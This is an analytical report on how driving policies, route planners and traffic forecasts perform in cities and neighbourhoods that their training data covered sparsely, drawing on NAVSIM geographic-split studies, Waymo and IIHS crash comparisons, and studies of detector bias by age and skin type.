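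CityNav, a planner that coordinates many vehicles at once, was trained on New York's road network and then tested on Chicago's. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) reports that it successfully routed 1,073 vehicles in Chicago, about twice as many as the best conventional search method. This is good evidence that the planner is useful in a new city, but finding out whether it lost any performance in the move would require comparing it with a version trained in Chicago.

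Research on travel-time forecasts includes the missing comparison between local and transferred models. In *TransferTraj*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained each model on vehicle trips in one city (Chengdu, Xi'an or Porto), then used it in the other two without further training. The table gives the average error in minutes for TransferTraj and for DOT, the strongest earlier model. The local figures for TransferTraj come from the version without extra tuning for travel times. The tuned version is more accurate, so using it would, if anything, make the loss from moving look larger.

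| City tested | City of training | DOT | TransferTraj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chengdu | Chengdu | 2.39 | 2.27 |
| Chengdu | Xi'an | 3.36 | 2.97 |
| Chengdu | Porto | 3.36 | 3.17 |
| Xi'an | Xi'an | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Xi'an | Chengdu | 3.56 | 3.24 |
| Xi'an | Porto | 4.20 | 3.96 |
| Porto | Porto | 1.79 | 1.32 |
| Porto | Chengdu | 2.32 | 1.99 |
| Porto | Xi'an | 2.53 | 2.00 |

In every comparison, the locally trained model performs better than the one trained elsewhere. TransferTraj was designed to transfer between cities, but its error is 8% to 52% higher when it is trained in a different city from the one where it is tested. The increase is smallest when the model is trained in Chengdu and tested in Xi'an, but it is 31% in the reverse direction, so transfer can work better in one direction than in the other.

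Comparing errors between cities can also mislead. A model trained without data from Porto had a smaller error there, in minutes, than a local model had in Chengdu. But as a percentage of trip time, errors were larger in Porto than in the other two cities, even for a model trained there. Comparing local and imported models within the same city avoids this problem.

Data from elsewhere can still help when some local data is available. *Multimodal Trajectory Representation Learning for Travel Time Estimation* (2025) tested a model trained first in one city and then in another. Training first in Chengdu improved its travel-time forecasts for Xi'an, but training first in Porto made its forecasts for Chengdu slightly worse, probably because traffic in the two Chinese cities is more alike, according to the paper. In *Graph RAG as Human Choice Model* (2025), a language model used 50 examples to predict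 how people would travel and for how long. Examples from San Francisco improved its predictions for Cambridge, and vice versa, but local examples worked better in both cities.

### Forecasts in districts with few sensors

A planner can also do badly in a district because the traffic forecasts it relies on are worse there. Google's planner, for example, takes predicted travel times as an input. *FairTP* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied forecasts in Hong Kong, with 938 road sensors, and San Diego, with 716. In Hong Kong, a standard forecasting model was notably less accurate in districts with few sensors.

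FairTP is a training method that can be added to existing models. It trains the model on 200 sensors at a time and regularly changes the selection. It aims to select equal numbers from each district and selects sensors with poor forecasts more often. It also penalizes differences in accuracy between districts and worse treatment of some sensors over time. Xia and colleagues applied it to seven forecasting models. The table shows the models with the largest and smallest reductions in each city. "Gap" is the average difference between two districts' percentage errors.

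| City | Model | Gap: before → after | Average error: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | D2STGNN | 1.87 → 0.82 | 1.99 → 1.93 |
| Hong Kong | DCRNN | 1.78 → 1.47 | 2.35 → 2.41 |
| San Diego | DSTAGNN | 1.11 → 0.58 | 22.01 → 18.21 |
| San Diego | DGCRN | 1.76 → 1.52 | 33.35 → 21.50 |

The largest reduction in the gap is 56%. The paper gives it as 128.69% because it divides by the new gap instead of the old one. Districts with few sensors improved, and those with many stayed about the same. Average error fell for all seven models in San Diego and four of the seven in Hong Kong. But a measure that gives extra weight to large errors got worse for six of the seven in Hong Kong, so the method may have reduced some small errors while making some large ones worse.

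Xia and colleagues credit the balanced selection of sensors for the smaller gap, but their own tests suggest that it was only part of the reason. When they replaced it with a fixed selection of sensors in proportion to the number in each district, D2STGNN's gap in Hong Kong was 1.04, so about four-fifths of the reduction remained. Balanced selection narrowed the gap further but raised the average error, which was 1.73 with the fixed selection.

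The results show that developers can reduce such a gap without installing new sensors, but leave unclear how much of the original gap came from having few sensors. The study defines a district's traffic level as the average of its sensor readings, and an average of three sensors fluctuates more than an average of thirty. Districts with few sensors might therefore be harder to forecast even for a perfect model.

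### Deliberately skewed trip data

*A Framework for Measuring and Benchmarking Fairness of Generative Crowd-Flow Models* (He, Sheera and colleagues, 2025) examines crowd-flow models trained on deliberately altered data. These models estimate how many people travel between each pair of areas, and city planners use them to decide where to build roads or add buses. The researchers took a week of phone-location data from New York State and Washington State and ranked areas by social vulnerability, an official US index based on income, housing, transport and other factors. They then shifted recorded trips towards or away from more vulnerable destinations, keeping the total from each starting area the same. They tested the models in areas that were not in the training data.

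In New York, a neural-network model trained on the original phone data was most accurate for trips between the least vulnerable areas and least accurate for trips between the most vulnerable. Training on more trips to vulnerable areas made accuracy more even but lower on average, and training on fewer did the opposite. Something besides the mix of trips must also have contributed to the gap. The original data may have covered vulnerable areas poorly, or trips there may be harder to predict from population and distance, the model's only inputs.

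A model with added data on land use, roads and amenities had the highest and most even accuracy in Washington, so accuracy and equality don't always conflict. The simplest model, a formula based on population and distance, was the least sensitive to skewed data overall.

The study's fairness measure compares accuracy across groups of areas and is best when accuracy is equal, so it would also improve if forecasts got worse in areas where they had been accurate. Skewing the data changed the mix of trips but not their number, so the experiment tests unbalanced data more than scarce data.

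Neither He et al. nor Xia et al. measured routes, so their results don't show how often a worse forecast leads to a worse route.

### Planners in public use

No known public audit compares a deployed planner's routes by neighbourhood. The closest work looks at where navigation apps send traffic. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) used simulations to show that traffic bunches up on highways and major roads when many drivers follow the apps' suggestions. This affects people who live beside those roads, but it doesn't show whether travellers from some neighbourhoods get slower routes than were available. *Future Directions in Human Mobility Science* (2024) describes research on how such apps affect cities as still in its early stages.

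Outsiders could test a planner by requesting routes in different neighbourhoods and timing them against the alternatives. Linking any difference in route quality between neighbourhoods to the training data would be harder, because they would also need to know how many trips the planner learned from in each place. Google says it can't release its routing data because of user privacy.

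## How do driving policies fare in places they have not seen?

Driving policies usually do worse in places that their training data left out, but estimates of the loss range from nothing to a large share of trips. Large public recordings of driving let researchers study this more closely than outsiders can study Google's route planner. Much of the detailed evidence comes from NAVSIM, the standard benchmark for policies that drive from sensor data.

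### How NAVSIM scores a driving policy

An end-to-end driving policy is a single model that turns sensor data into a planned path. Its inputs are camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, a navigation command such as "turn left", and sometimes laser measurements (LiDAR). On NAVSIM, the output is a path for the next four seconds.

Training relies mostly on imitation learning, in which the model learns to copy the human driver's path in each recorded scene. Some models add a second step. For example, DrivoR, from *Driving on Registers* (2026), proposes many paths, predicts how well each would score, and picks the one with the highest predicted score.

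NAVSIM uses recordings from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. It has about 103,000 scenes for developing models and 12,000 for testing them. It leaves out scenes that a car could handle by keeping a constant speed and direction.

The main score is PDMS, short for Predictive Driver Model Score. *S2Planner* (2026) gives the formula as

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2C) / 12.

Each part lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually multiply the result by 100.

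| Part | What it measures |
|---|---|
| NC | Avoiding collisions that are the car's fault |
| DAC | Staying on the drivable area |
| EP | Progress along the route, compared with what a rule-based planner could safely achieve |
| TTC | Keeping enough time to avoid hitting anything |
| C | Comfort |

Suppose a plan stays on the road, hits nothing, keeps a safe gap and is comfortable, but makes only 80% of the possible progress. Its score is (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or about 92 points. If the same plan leaves the road, its DAC is 0, which makes the whole score 0.

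PDMS works as the return for a four-second episode, although it multiplies some of its parts instead of adding them. *NAVSIM* (2024) calls the simulation "non-reactive" because other road users repeat their recorded movements even if the car gets in their way. The model also plans only once per scene, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. PDMS therefore does not measure the compounding errors that make long trips difficult.

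### Streets that the training cars had already driven

NAVSIM keeps its training and test scenes separate, but most test scenes come from streets that also appear in the training data. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. A model could score well partly because it had learned the layout of those streets.

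To measure this effect, Poh and colleagues made a geographically disjoint split, assigning whole regions of each city to training, validation or testing. This cut the overlap between training and test scenes from 89.6% to 0.2%. They trained four models on each split and compared the two versions of each model on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. Only the version from the original split could have trained on other drives along the same streets.

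DiffusionDrive uses cameras and LiDAR, while LTF (Latent TransFuser) and DrivoR use only cameras. Ego-MLP has no sensors and plans from the car's own motion, so it cannot recognize a place.

| Model | PDMS, original split | PDMS, geographic split | Loss | Scenes scored zero: original → geographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 5.4% → 10.6% |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 12.1% → 15.1% |
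| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 2.7% → 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 28.4% → 30.1% |

Ego-MLP's loss gives a rough idea of how much the two training sets differ in other ways, such as their mix of cities. Subtracting it leaves a loss of about 2 to 5 points for the models with sensors.

Both versions had to be tested on the same scenes to show the full effect. When Poh and colleagues scored each version on its own split's test set, as is normal for a benchmark, LTF lost only 0.3 points and Ego-MLP gained 2.3. The different mix of scenes in the new test set hid much of the effect.

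Most of the loss came from complete failures. The share of scenes scored zero roughly doubled for DiffusionDrive and DrivoR, while the average score for the remaining scenes fell by at most 1.4 points. For DiffusionDrive, the increase was about one extra failed plan in every twenty scenes. Plans that left the road by more than half a metre accounted for almost half of DiffusionDrive's loss, while DrivoR's loss came mainly from smaller departures.

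Some of these zero scores came from small errors. On one narrow road in Pittsburgh, DiffusionDrive and LTF both scored 98 when trained on the original split. When trained on the geographic split, they scored 0 because they planned a path a few decimetres farther left, just off the drivable area. A real car would replan before it got there and might correct the error, but NAVSIM doesn't test whether it would.

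The losses were concentrated on streets that the original training drives had covered. Poh and colleagues counted a scene as covered if one of those drives had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points in the 6,769 covered scenes but only 0.7 in the other 1,172. DrivoR lost 4.0 and 0.3 points respectively. LTF lost 5.0 points in the covered scenes and gained 2.8 in the others, but the gain disappeared when they left out about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore. Training on the original split therefore improved the models' driving on the streets it covered, with no sign of improvement elsewhere.

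Training DiffusionDrive on the test scene itself raised its score by about 7 points, and training it on another drive along the same street raised it by almost as much.

The maps that DiffusionDrive and LTF draw are further evidence of memorization. Both models learn to map the area around the car as a side task. When DiffusionDrive was trained on the original split, its predicted road overlapped with the true road by 66% where the sensors could see it and by 65% where they couldn't. When it was trained on the geographic split, the overlaps were 54% and 48%. Removing the mapping task from training barely changed DiffusionDrive's loss and increased LTF's, so the models can memorize places without being taught to draw maps.

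The main result is fairly secure for DiffusionDrive and LTF, which Poh and colleagues trained three times on each split. The version trained on the geographic split scored lower in every pairing of runs. DrivoR and Ego-MLP had only one run per split. The losses also appeared in a separate set of 3,859 scenes, where DiffusionDrive lost 8.7 points and LTF lost 4.8.

On nuScenes, a second dataset with about 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, the SparseDrive planner had an average collision rate of 0.08% on the usual split and 0.79% on a geographic split. Its mapping accuracy fell by 59%. Poh and colleagues did not report a same-scene comparison for nuScenes, so harder test scenes may account for some of the increase in collisions.

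### Results by city

Both training sets include all four NAVSIM cities, but in very unequal amounts. The table shows each city's share of the data and the points each model lost on the covered streets.

| City | Original training scenes | Geographic training scenes | Original test scenes | DiffusionDrive loss | LTF loss | DrivoR loss | Ego-MLP loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 73.9% | 66.6% | 33.5% | 3.8 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
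| Boston | 10.8% | 15.3% | 30.7% | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Pittsburgh | 9.2% | 8.7% | 20.1% | 16.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 | 3.9 |
| Singapore | 6.1% | 9.4% | 15.8% | 6.5 | 3.4 | 3.7 | −2.4 |

DrivoR lost little performance in Las Vegas, which supplies almost three-quarters of the original training data. Pittsburgh supplies less than a tenth, and all three models with sensors lost the most there. This might suggest that models depend more on familiar streets in cities with little data, because they have fewer similar streets to learn from.

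Singapore doesn't fit that pattern well, because it has the smallest share of the original data but had much smaller losses than Pittsburgh. The geographic training set contains about 50% more scenes from Singapore, the only one of the four cities where people drive on the left, and the extra scenes probably offset part of the loss. Even Ego-MLP improved there. With only four cities and a different data mix in each split, the results can't establish how a city's share affects performance.

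The city mix can't explain the overall result, because the models with sensors also lost more on streets that the original drives had covered than on streets they had missed within Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh, although for DrivoR in Boston the difference was small enough to be chance. In Las Vegas, only 41 scenes were on missed streets, too few for a useful comparison.

### A planner that drives from memory

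Knowing a street can be worth a great deal on NAVSIM. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, tested a version of DrivoR that couldn't see the road at all. They built it in three steps:

1. They ran DrivoR's image encoder on the training drives and stored its compressed description of each scene, with the car's position and heading.
2. At test time, they replaced the camera images with up to ten stored descriptions from within 20 metres, taking at most one from each earlier drive.
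3. They retrained the planner to use these "memories" together with the car's current motion and navigation command.

The memories show the layout of the road and perhaps how busy it tends to be, but not where other cars are now or whether the light is red.

| Planner's information, besides its own motion and command | NAVSIM score (PDMS) | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.9 | 11.6 |
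| Memories of earlier drives | 91.1 | 34.7 |
| Current camera images | 93.7 | 61.0 |

The planner came within 2.6 points of the camera version on NAVSIM without seeing any of the traffic. Löwens and colleagues partly attribute this to the short test. If the recorded driver had begun to brake for a red light, the car's initial motion already shows the braking, and the planner only has to continue it for four seconds. The planner also drove cautiously where traffic was likely to be dense. Its progress score was 86.0, compared with 90.0 for the camera version, but it avoided most collisions.

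Caution was much less effective on Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark with longer routes. There the car starts from a standstill, its decisions affect what happens next, and it must handle events such as pedestrians stepping out. The memory planner successfully completed 9.5% of routes, and the camera version 30.5%. A high NAVSIM score is therefore better evidence that a model has learned the road than that it can respond to other people.

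This planner shows how much performance could depend on which streets the training data covers. With one memory per scene, it scored 89.8 on NAVSIM. On a street that no training car had driven, it would have no memories and would have to plan from its own motion and the navigation command, like the version that scored 72.9. But an ordinary planner has cameras that show the layout of a new street, so Löwens and colleagues tested separately whether the camera version of DrivoR also relied on memorized places.

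### The Pittsburgh tests

Löwens and colleagues trained DrivoR with and without the Pittsburgh data, then tested both versions in Pittsburgh. They used NAVSIMv2, a newer version of the benchmark with a stricter score called EPDMS. The score rose from 39.0 to 42.7 when the city was left out of training. On Bench2Drive, removing two of the simulator's towns from training also did not lower the driving score in those towns, which was 61.0 with them included and 61.2 without them. They concluded that memorized locations were unlikely to be the main explanation for DrivoR's performance.

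Three months later, Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh test with other models on recorded scenes, and performance fell sharply.

| Test in Pittsburgh | Model | Trained with Pittsburgh | Trained without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIMv2, both stages | DrivoR | 39.0 | 42.7 | +3.7 |
| NAVSIMv1, recorded scenes | DiffusionDrive | 85.8 | 75.0 | −10.8 |
| NAVSIMv1, recorded scenes | LTF | 79.4 | 68.8 | −10.6 |
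| NAVSIMv1, recorded scenes | Ego-MLP | 55.4 | 52.1 | −3.3 |
| NAVSIMv2, recorded first stage only | DiffusionDrive | 68.3 | 48.9 | −19.4 |
| NAVSIMv2, recorded first stage only | LTF | 62.3 | 46.4 | −15.9 |
| NAVSIMv2, recorded first stage only | Ego-MLP | 38.1 | 35.2 | −2.9 |

Leaving out Pittsburgh lowered each model's score by less than a point on the NAVSIMv1 scenes from the other three cities. The smaller training set therefore can't explain the fall on Pittsburgh scenes, where the models needed data from that city.

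One possible reason for the disagreement is the second stage of NAVSIMv2. The model first plans from a recorded scene, then plans again from computer-generated views of places the car might have reached. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that the benchmark averages the scores from these follow-up scenes, giving the most weight to those closest to the end of the first plan, and multiplies the result by the first-stage score. The follow-up scenes shift and rotate the car away from the recorded path. A model that has memorized the usual path along a street may gain little from that memory when it starts somewhere else, and the generated images may also make the street harder to recognize.

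The second stage probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the two-stage score also includes the first stage. DiffusionDrive lost 28% of its first-stage score without the Pittsburgh data. If DrivoR lost as much, its second-stage results would have to improve by roughly 40% to keep the combined score unchanged.

The models may differ. Löwens and colleagues ran the Pittsburgh test only on DrivoR, and Poh and colleagues only on the other three. But DrivoR also seems susceptible to the problem, since it lost 9.1 points on covered Pittsburgh streets under the geographic split, even though that training set still contained other parts of the city.

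Chance could also have contributed. NAVSIMv2 has only 174 recorded first-stage scenes from Pittsburgh, from 19 drives. DiffusionDrive's loss of 19.4 points on those scenes has a 95% interval of 12.0 to 28.9, so DrivoR's gain of 3.7 points may be mostly chance. The training data may have differed too. Löwens and colleagues report keeping about 80% of the training scenes after removing Pittsburgh, while Poh and colleagues kept 91%. Finally, other vehicles could react to the car in the first test but not in the second.

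To settle the question, researchers could train DrivoR several times with and without Pittsburgh and report its scores for the two stages separately. If only the first-stage score fell without Pittsburgh, that would suggest that the generated scenes hide the effect of memorized streets. If neither score fell, DrivoR would seem to depend less on local data than the other models. It would also help to run LTF on the second stage, which is feasible because LTF needs only cameras. DiffusionDrive can't run on that stage because it needs LiDAR data, which the generated scenes lack. Extending the geographic split to the second stage would take more work, because each scene takes one to two hours to reconstruct.

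The two papers' conclusions differ less than their Pittsburgh results do. Löwens and colleagues argue only that memorized places are not the main source of DrivoR's performance, and its score fell only from 93.2 to 89.7 under the geographic split. Most, but not all, of what it learned carried over to new streets. The results on recorded scenes are the better guide to what happens when a car first arrives on an unfamiliar street, because its cameras will capture real images from a normal position on the road. The generated scenes are more relevant to what happens after the car has drifted from that position.

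### From one city to another

Training and testing in different cities removes any help from familiar streets. *CityGen* (2026) points out that the usual nuScenes test doesn't separate cities this way, because its training and test scenes both come from Boston and Singapore.

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a policy to copy drivers in Boston and tested it in Singapore. The policy received the positions of nearby vehicles and roads directly, so it didn't have to interpret camera images. It succeeded if the car came close enough to its goal within the nine-second test. The policy controlled every moving vehicle in the scene, so one car's mistake could hinder another.

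| Policy tested in Singapore | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 19.5% |
| Trained in Boston | 42.3% |
| Trained in Singapore | 55.5% |
| Recorded human driving, converted to the policy's set of actions | 88.3% |

Both learned policies had 3,200 training scenarios. In Singapore, the policy trained in Boston failed in 57.7% of cases and the local policy failed in 44.5%, a difference of about 13 percentage points. Most of the failures therefore reflect the limits of copying a fairly small set of drives, wherever they were recorded. Familiar streets may also have helped the local policy, because Wang and colleagues did not separate each city's training and test scenarios by location.

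The types of failure differed between the two directions of transfer.

| Outcome | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road only | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Hit another vehicle only | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Did both | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Ran out of time | 20.5% | 33.3% |
| All failures | 57.7% | 63.3% |

Leaving the road was the most common problem in Singapore. In Boston, more cars collided and more failed to reach their goals in time. In one Boston test, a car trained in Singapore kept to the left and hit another car head-on. When Wang and colleagues trained the Boston policy further on a simulated map of Singapore, its success rate rose above 90%, so Singapore's streets were not too difficult for a policy of this kind.

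Performance can also vary within a new city. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained the camera-based planner SparseDrive on Boston data and tested it in three districts of Singapore. The planner didn't control the car, so the collision rate below is based on comparing its planned paths with recorded traffic.

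| Location | Average distance from the human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

The collision rate in Holland Village was five times the rate in Queenstown, although the same planner was new to both districts. Queenstown and One-North had nearly the same path error but very different collision rates, so an audit that measured only distance from the human path would not have detected the difference in collisions. Adapting the model during the test lowered the collision rate in all three districts.

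These results don't separate the effect of the missing data from the difficulty of the districts, because Fang and colleagues give no matching results for a planner trained in Singapore. The Boston figure may also make the planner look better than it is. Poh and colleagues cite an overlap of about 85% between training and test locations in the standard nuScenes split, so the planner had probably seen many of the Boston test streets. The fiftyfold difference between Boston and Holland Village deserves little weight because the Boston rate is so close to zero.

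Saleem and Kim (2026), in *CORAL*, found a similar spread in simulation. They trained a policy by reinforcement learning in one simulated town, where it then reached its goal in 99% of tests. In seven new towns, its success rate averaged 87% and ranged from 68% to 98%. However, the policy ran a smaller share of the red lights it met in one of the new towns (15%) than in the training town (40%).

The simulation had no other traffic, and the policy received a planned route, so the success rates are probably higher than they would be on real streets. Saleem and Kim trained the policy only once and didn't train a local policy in each new town. Their results show how widely performance can vary between new places, but not why.

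### What operators publish by city

Real driverless cars have much better safety records than these test results might suggest, at least where they operate. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars drove more than 270 million miles through June 2026 with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by US insurers, made an independent comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It covered a shorter record, about 50 million driverless miles, and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. Axios, in *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), described this as some of the strongest evidence yet that driverless vehicles can be safer than human drivers. Both comparisons give results by city. In the table, Waymo's city figures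 come from an earlier version of its safety page than its mileage figures do.

| City | Waymo's driverless miles through June 2026 | Injury crashes compared with humans (Waymo) | Police-reportable crashes compared with humans (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million (whole Bay Area) | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 64% fewer | 71% fewer |
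| Austin | 21.1 million | 80% fewer | 4% more |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | Not shown | Not included |

San Francisco has the largest reduction in Waymo's figures but a much smaller one than Phoenix or Los Angeles in the IIHS figures. The comparisons cover different periods and types of crash, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but they make it hard to say in which city the cars perform best. The IIHS result for Austin is based on a relatively small sample, so it isn't good evidence that the cars were less safe there.

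Other companies' results are harder to assess. IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because no other operator's mileage was available.

A new service area has no published safety result when the driving policy has the least experience there. In its September 2025 release notes, Waymo (2025) explained that it had left Atlanta and Mountain View out of both the city comparisons and the combined figure because the cars had driven too few miles there. Waymo has since added Atlanta to the combined figure, although the earlier version of the page still gave no separate result for the city. Waiting for more data is reasonable, since a rate based on a handful of crashes would be misleading.

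The same problem makes neighbourhoods hard to compare. IIHS counted 64 crashes during driverless operation, about 1.3 per million miles. The corresponding human rate would be about 4 per million. In a neighbourhood where the cars had driven 100,000 miles, the most likely number of crashes would be zero at either rate. A city's average could therefore include a neighbourhood where the cars perform much worse, and finding out from crashes alone would take years of driving.

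No amount of driving inside a service area can show how driverless cars would perform outside it. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the areas where it operates, and it chooses those areas. If it starts with places where its cars do well, their average performance will be better than it would be across the whole city. Waymo has no driverless trips to count on the streets it leaves out. The same lack of coverage prevents an analyst from valuing a route no logged driver took, but here the missing data are test results.

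Wang and colleagues note that developers normally record human driving in a new city and retrain their policies on it before they expand there. Even the first public trips in a new city are therefore not a test of zero-shot transfer, and the published record does not show how driverless cars would have performed without local data.

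## Do gaps between places become gaps between groups of people?

A gap between places becomes a gap between groups when the groups live or travel in different places, even if the policy has no information about anyone's income or ethnicity. In the invented town, the planner with a single slowness factor adds 2 minutes to each trip in South and none in North. If 80% of the town's poorer residents and 20% of its richer residents live in South, and everyone travels within their own district, poorer residents lose an average of 1.6 minutes per trip and richer residents lose 0.4, a gap of 1.2 minutes.

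For any two groups A and B in the town, the calculation is

gap between groups = (share of A living in South − share of B living in South) × gap between districts.

If the two shares are equal, the gap between the groups is zero, however badly the planner does in South. The calculation assumes that the planner serves everybody within a district equally well, which isn't always true.

### How location stands in for race or income

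In many parts of the United States, postcodes still correlate with race. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trace this partly to redlining, the now-illegal practice of refusing mortgages and insurance to people in certain neighbourhoods because of their race or ethnicity. They cite research showing that ride-hailing trips in Chicago tended to cost more if they began or ended in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents or more poverty. They also cite a Bloomberg investigation that found that Amazon's same-day delivery disproportionately left out minority neighbourhoods, and that income differences didn't fully explain the pattern. Sparse training data may have had nothing to do with either case, but both show how a decision about places can affect groups unequally.

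Saxena and colleagues point out that leaving race and income out of a model, an approach known as "fairness through unawareness", doesn't prevent this. A route planner can't also leave out location, since it needs the traveller's position to work.

### Who is in the data?

BDD100K is a large public set of driving videos that drivers in New York and Northern California recorded and uploaded. In *REVISE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) sorted the New York postcodes into ten equal groups by average income. The two richest groups had far more images per square mile than the other eight. Richer postcodes might just have more roads per square mile, so the researchers also counted images per resident, and a large difference remained. But an office district can have busy streets and few residents, so images per mile of road would measure coverage better.

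Pedestrians and bicycles also appeared more often in images from richer postcodes, so a model trained on BDD100K would learn about pedestrians mostly from those areas. Wang and colleagues didn't train a driving model, so their counts don't show that one would drive worse in poorer postcodes. But worse driving there is plausible, because the models in the NAVSIM tests did better on streets that the training cars had covered.

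A better-known example is Street Bump, an app that Boston launched in 2012. As users drove, it recorded bumps in the road with the phone's motion sensor and satellite positioning. According to the Volpe Center's *Mapping Speed Bumps from Your Mobile* (2014), the city sent a crew when numerous users had logged a bump at the same spot. Under this rule, a street with few app users would wait longer for a repair than an equally bumpy street with many.

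Education Week (2013) reported a warning from the researcher Kate Crawford that the app only collected data where many people had smartphones, mostly in wealthier areas, and would also miss areas with many older residents. Flynn, Guha and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness in Space-Time* that the app had under-reported potholes in lower-income neighbourhoods, but they cited earlier work and gave no figures. Crawford, quoted in CRN's *MIT Professor*, described a future that "we might see", based on who owned phones.

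The City of Boston's *Street Bump* page reports that sunken manhole covers caused four times as many bumps as potholes, and that the city and utility companies fixed 1,250 of the worst covers. The page doesn't break these results down by district. The app very likely under-reported problems in poorer areas, but the published record doesn't show by how much, or whether those areas got fewer repairs. Boston can now compare residents' reports with a computer-vision survey of its streets, which, as Data-Smart City Solutions points out, finds problems whether or not residents report them.

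In a more complete example, with much lower stakes, the make-up of a mobile game's contributors affected what the game offered in each neighbourhood. The places where *Pokémon Go* players collect items were chosen using locations submitted by players of an earlier game, *Ingress*. Flynn and colleagues cite research that found these places concentrated in mostly White neighbourhoods, mainly because of who had played *Ingress*.

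Coverage can also differ between people in the same neighbourhood. Stanford HAI describes a study which found that the phone-location database most widely used in COVID-19 research under-counted older people, especially older people of colour. A district could therefore have plenty of phone records but few from its older residents. California had used the database to decide where to impose stay-at-home rules.

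### A rescue drone that finds mostly young people

*Fair navigation planning* (Brandão, 2020) simulated a drone searching for disaster victims in Oxford. The drone leaves a base, can fly only a limited distance before recharging, and uses census data to head for densely populated areas. The area around the base is central and has many students, so a thorough search there finds many people, most of them young. Older people live farther out and more spread apart. Ethnic groups are also unevenly distributed, and a person's chance of being found was strongly correlated with both age and ethnicity.

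This is hard to defend in disaster response, where an accepted principle is to help those most at risk first, often including children and older adults. Brandão therefore looked for routes that found a mix of ages closer to that of the whole city. The closer the match, the fewer people the drone found in total, and no route matched the city exactly. A poorly chosen target could even leave everyone worse off. For example, routes that aimed for equal numbers of men and women could find fewer of both than routes that aimed for the city's actual proportions.

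The drone follows a planner rather than a learned policy, and its census data covered the whole city. The inequality came from where people live, combined with the goal of finding as many as possible on a short flight, so more data would not have removed it. A gap between groups therefore does not by itself show that a policy's training data were sparse.

### Pedestrian detection by skin type and age

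A driving system can also treat people differently on the same street if its cameras detect some of them less reliably. The best-known evidence comes from Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*. They labelled people in BDD100K images as having lighter or darker skin, using a medical scale of how easily skin burns, and tested eight detectors trained on a general collection of photographs.

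A detector draws a box around each person, and researchers count the box as correct if it overlaps enough with the true box. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. When Wilson and colleagues required an overlap of 75%, the average precision score was 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. When they required 50%, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well, but drew less exact boxes around people with darker skin.

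Wilson and colleagues checked several possible explanations for the gap. It remained when they excluded partly hidden people and when they looked only at daytime images. It reversed in the night images, but those included only 15 darker-skinned people.

Thin coverage of darker-skinned people in BDD100K may also contribute to the gap, but it can't be the whole explanation. The labelled training images contained 2,724 lighter-skinned people and 789 darker-skinned people. When the researchers tripled the weight of the darker-skinned examples, the detector's strict score rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people, so most of the gap remained. A detector of the same design had a larger gap when trained on the general photographs instead of BDD100K.

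The study's main weakness is its small size. The test images included only 100 darker-skinned people, and Wilson and colleagues calculated that the score for this group could be off by up to 17 points, which is more than the gap they found. Confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. The result justified further investigation, but little can be concluded from it about the cars on the road today.

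*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a later and larger study, tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets and measured the percentage of pedestrians each one missed. The table shows the averages.

| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
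| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |

Age made by far the biggest difference. All eight detectors missed children more often than adults. Faster R-CNN, for example, missed 5% of adults and 26% of children. The detectors missed women and men at almost the same rate by day, but missed women more often at night.

The small difference by skin type ran in the opposite direction from the one in 2019. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Li and colleagues required an overlap of only 50%, and Wilson and colleagues had also found almost no gap at that level. Li and colleagues also reused the skin labels from the earlier study, so their result is not fully independent of it.

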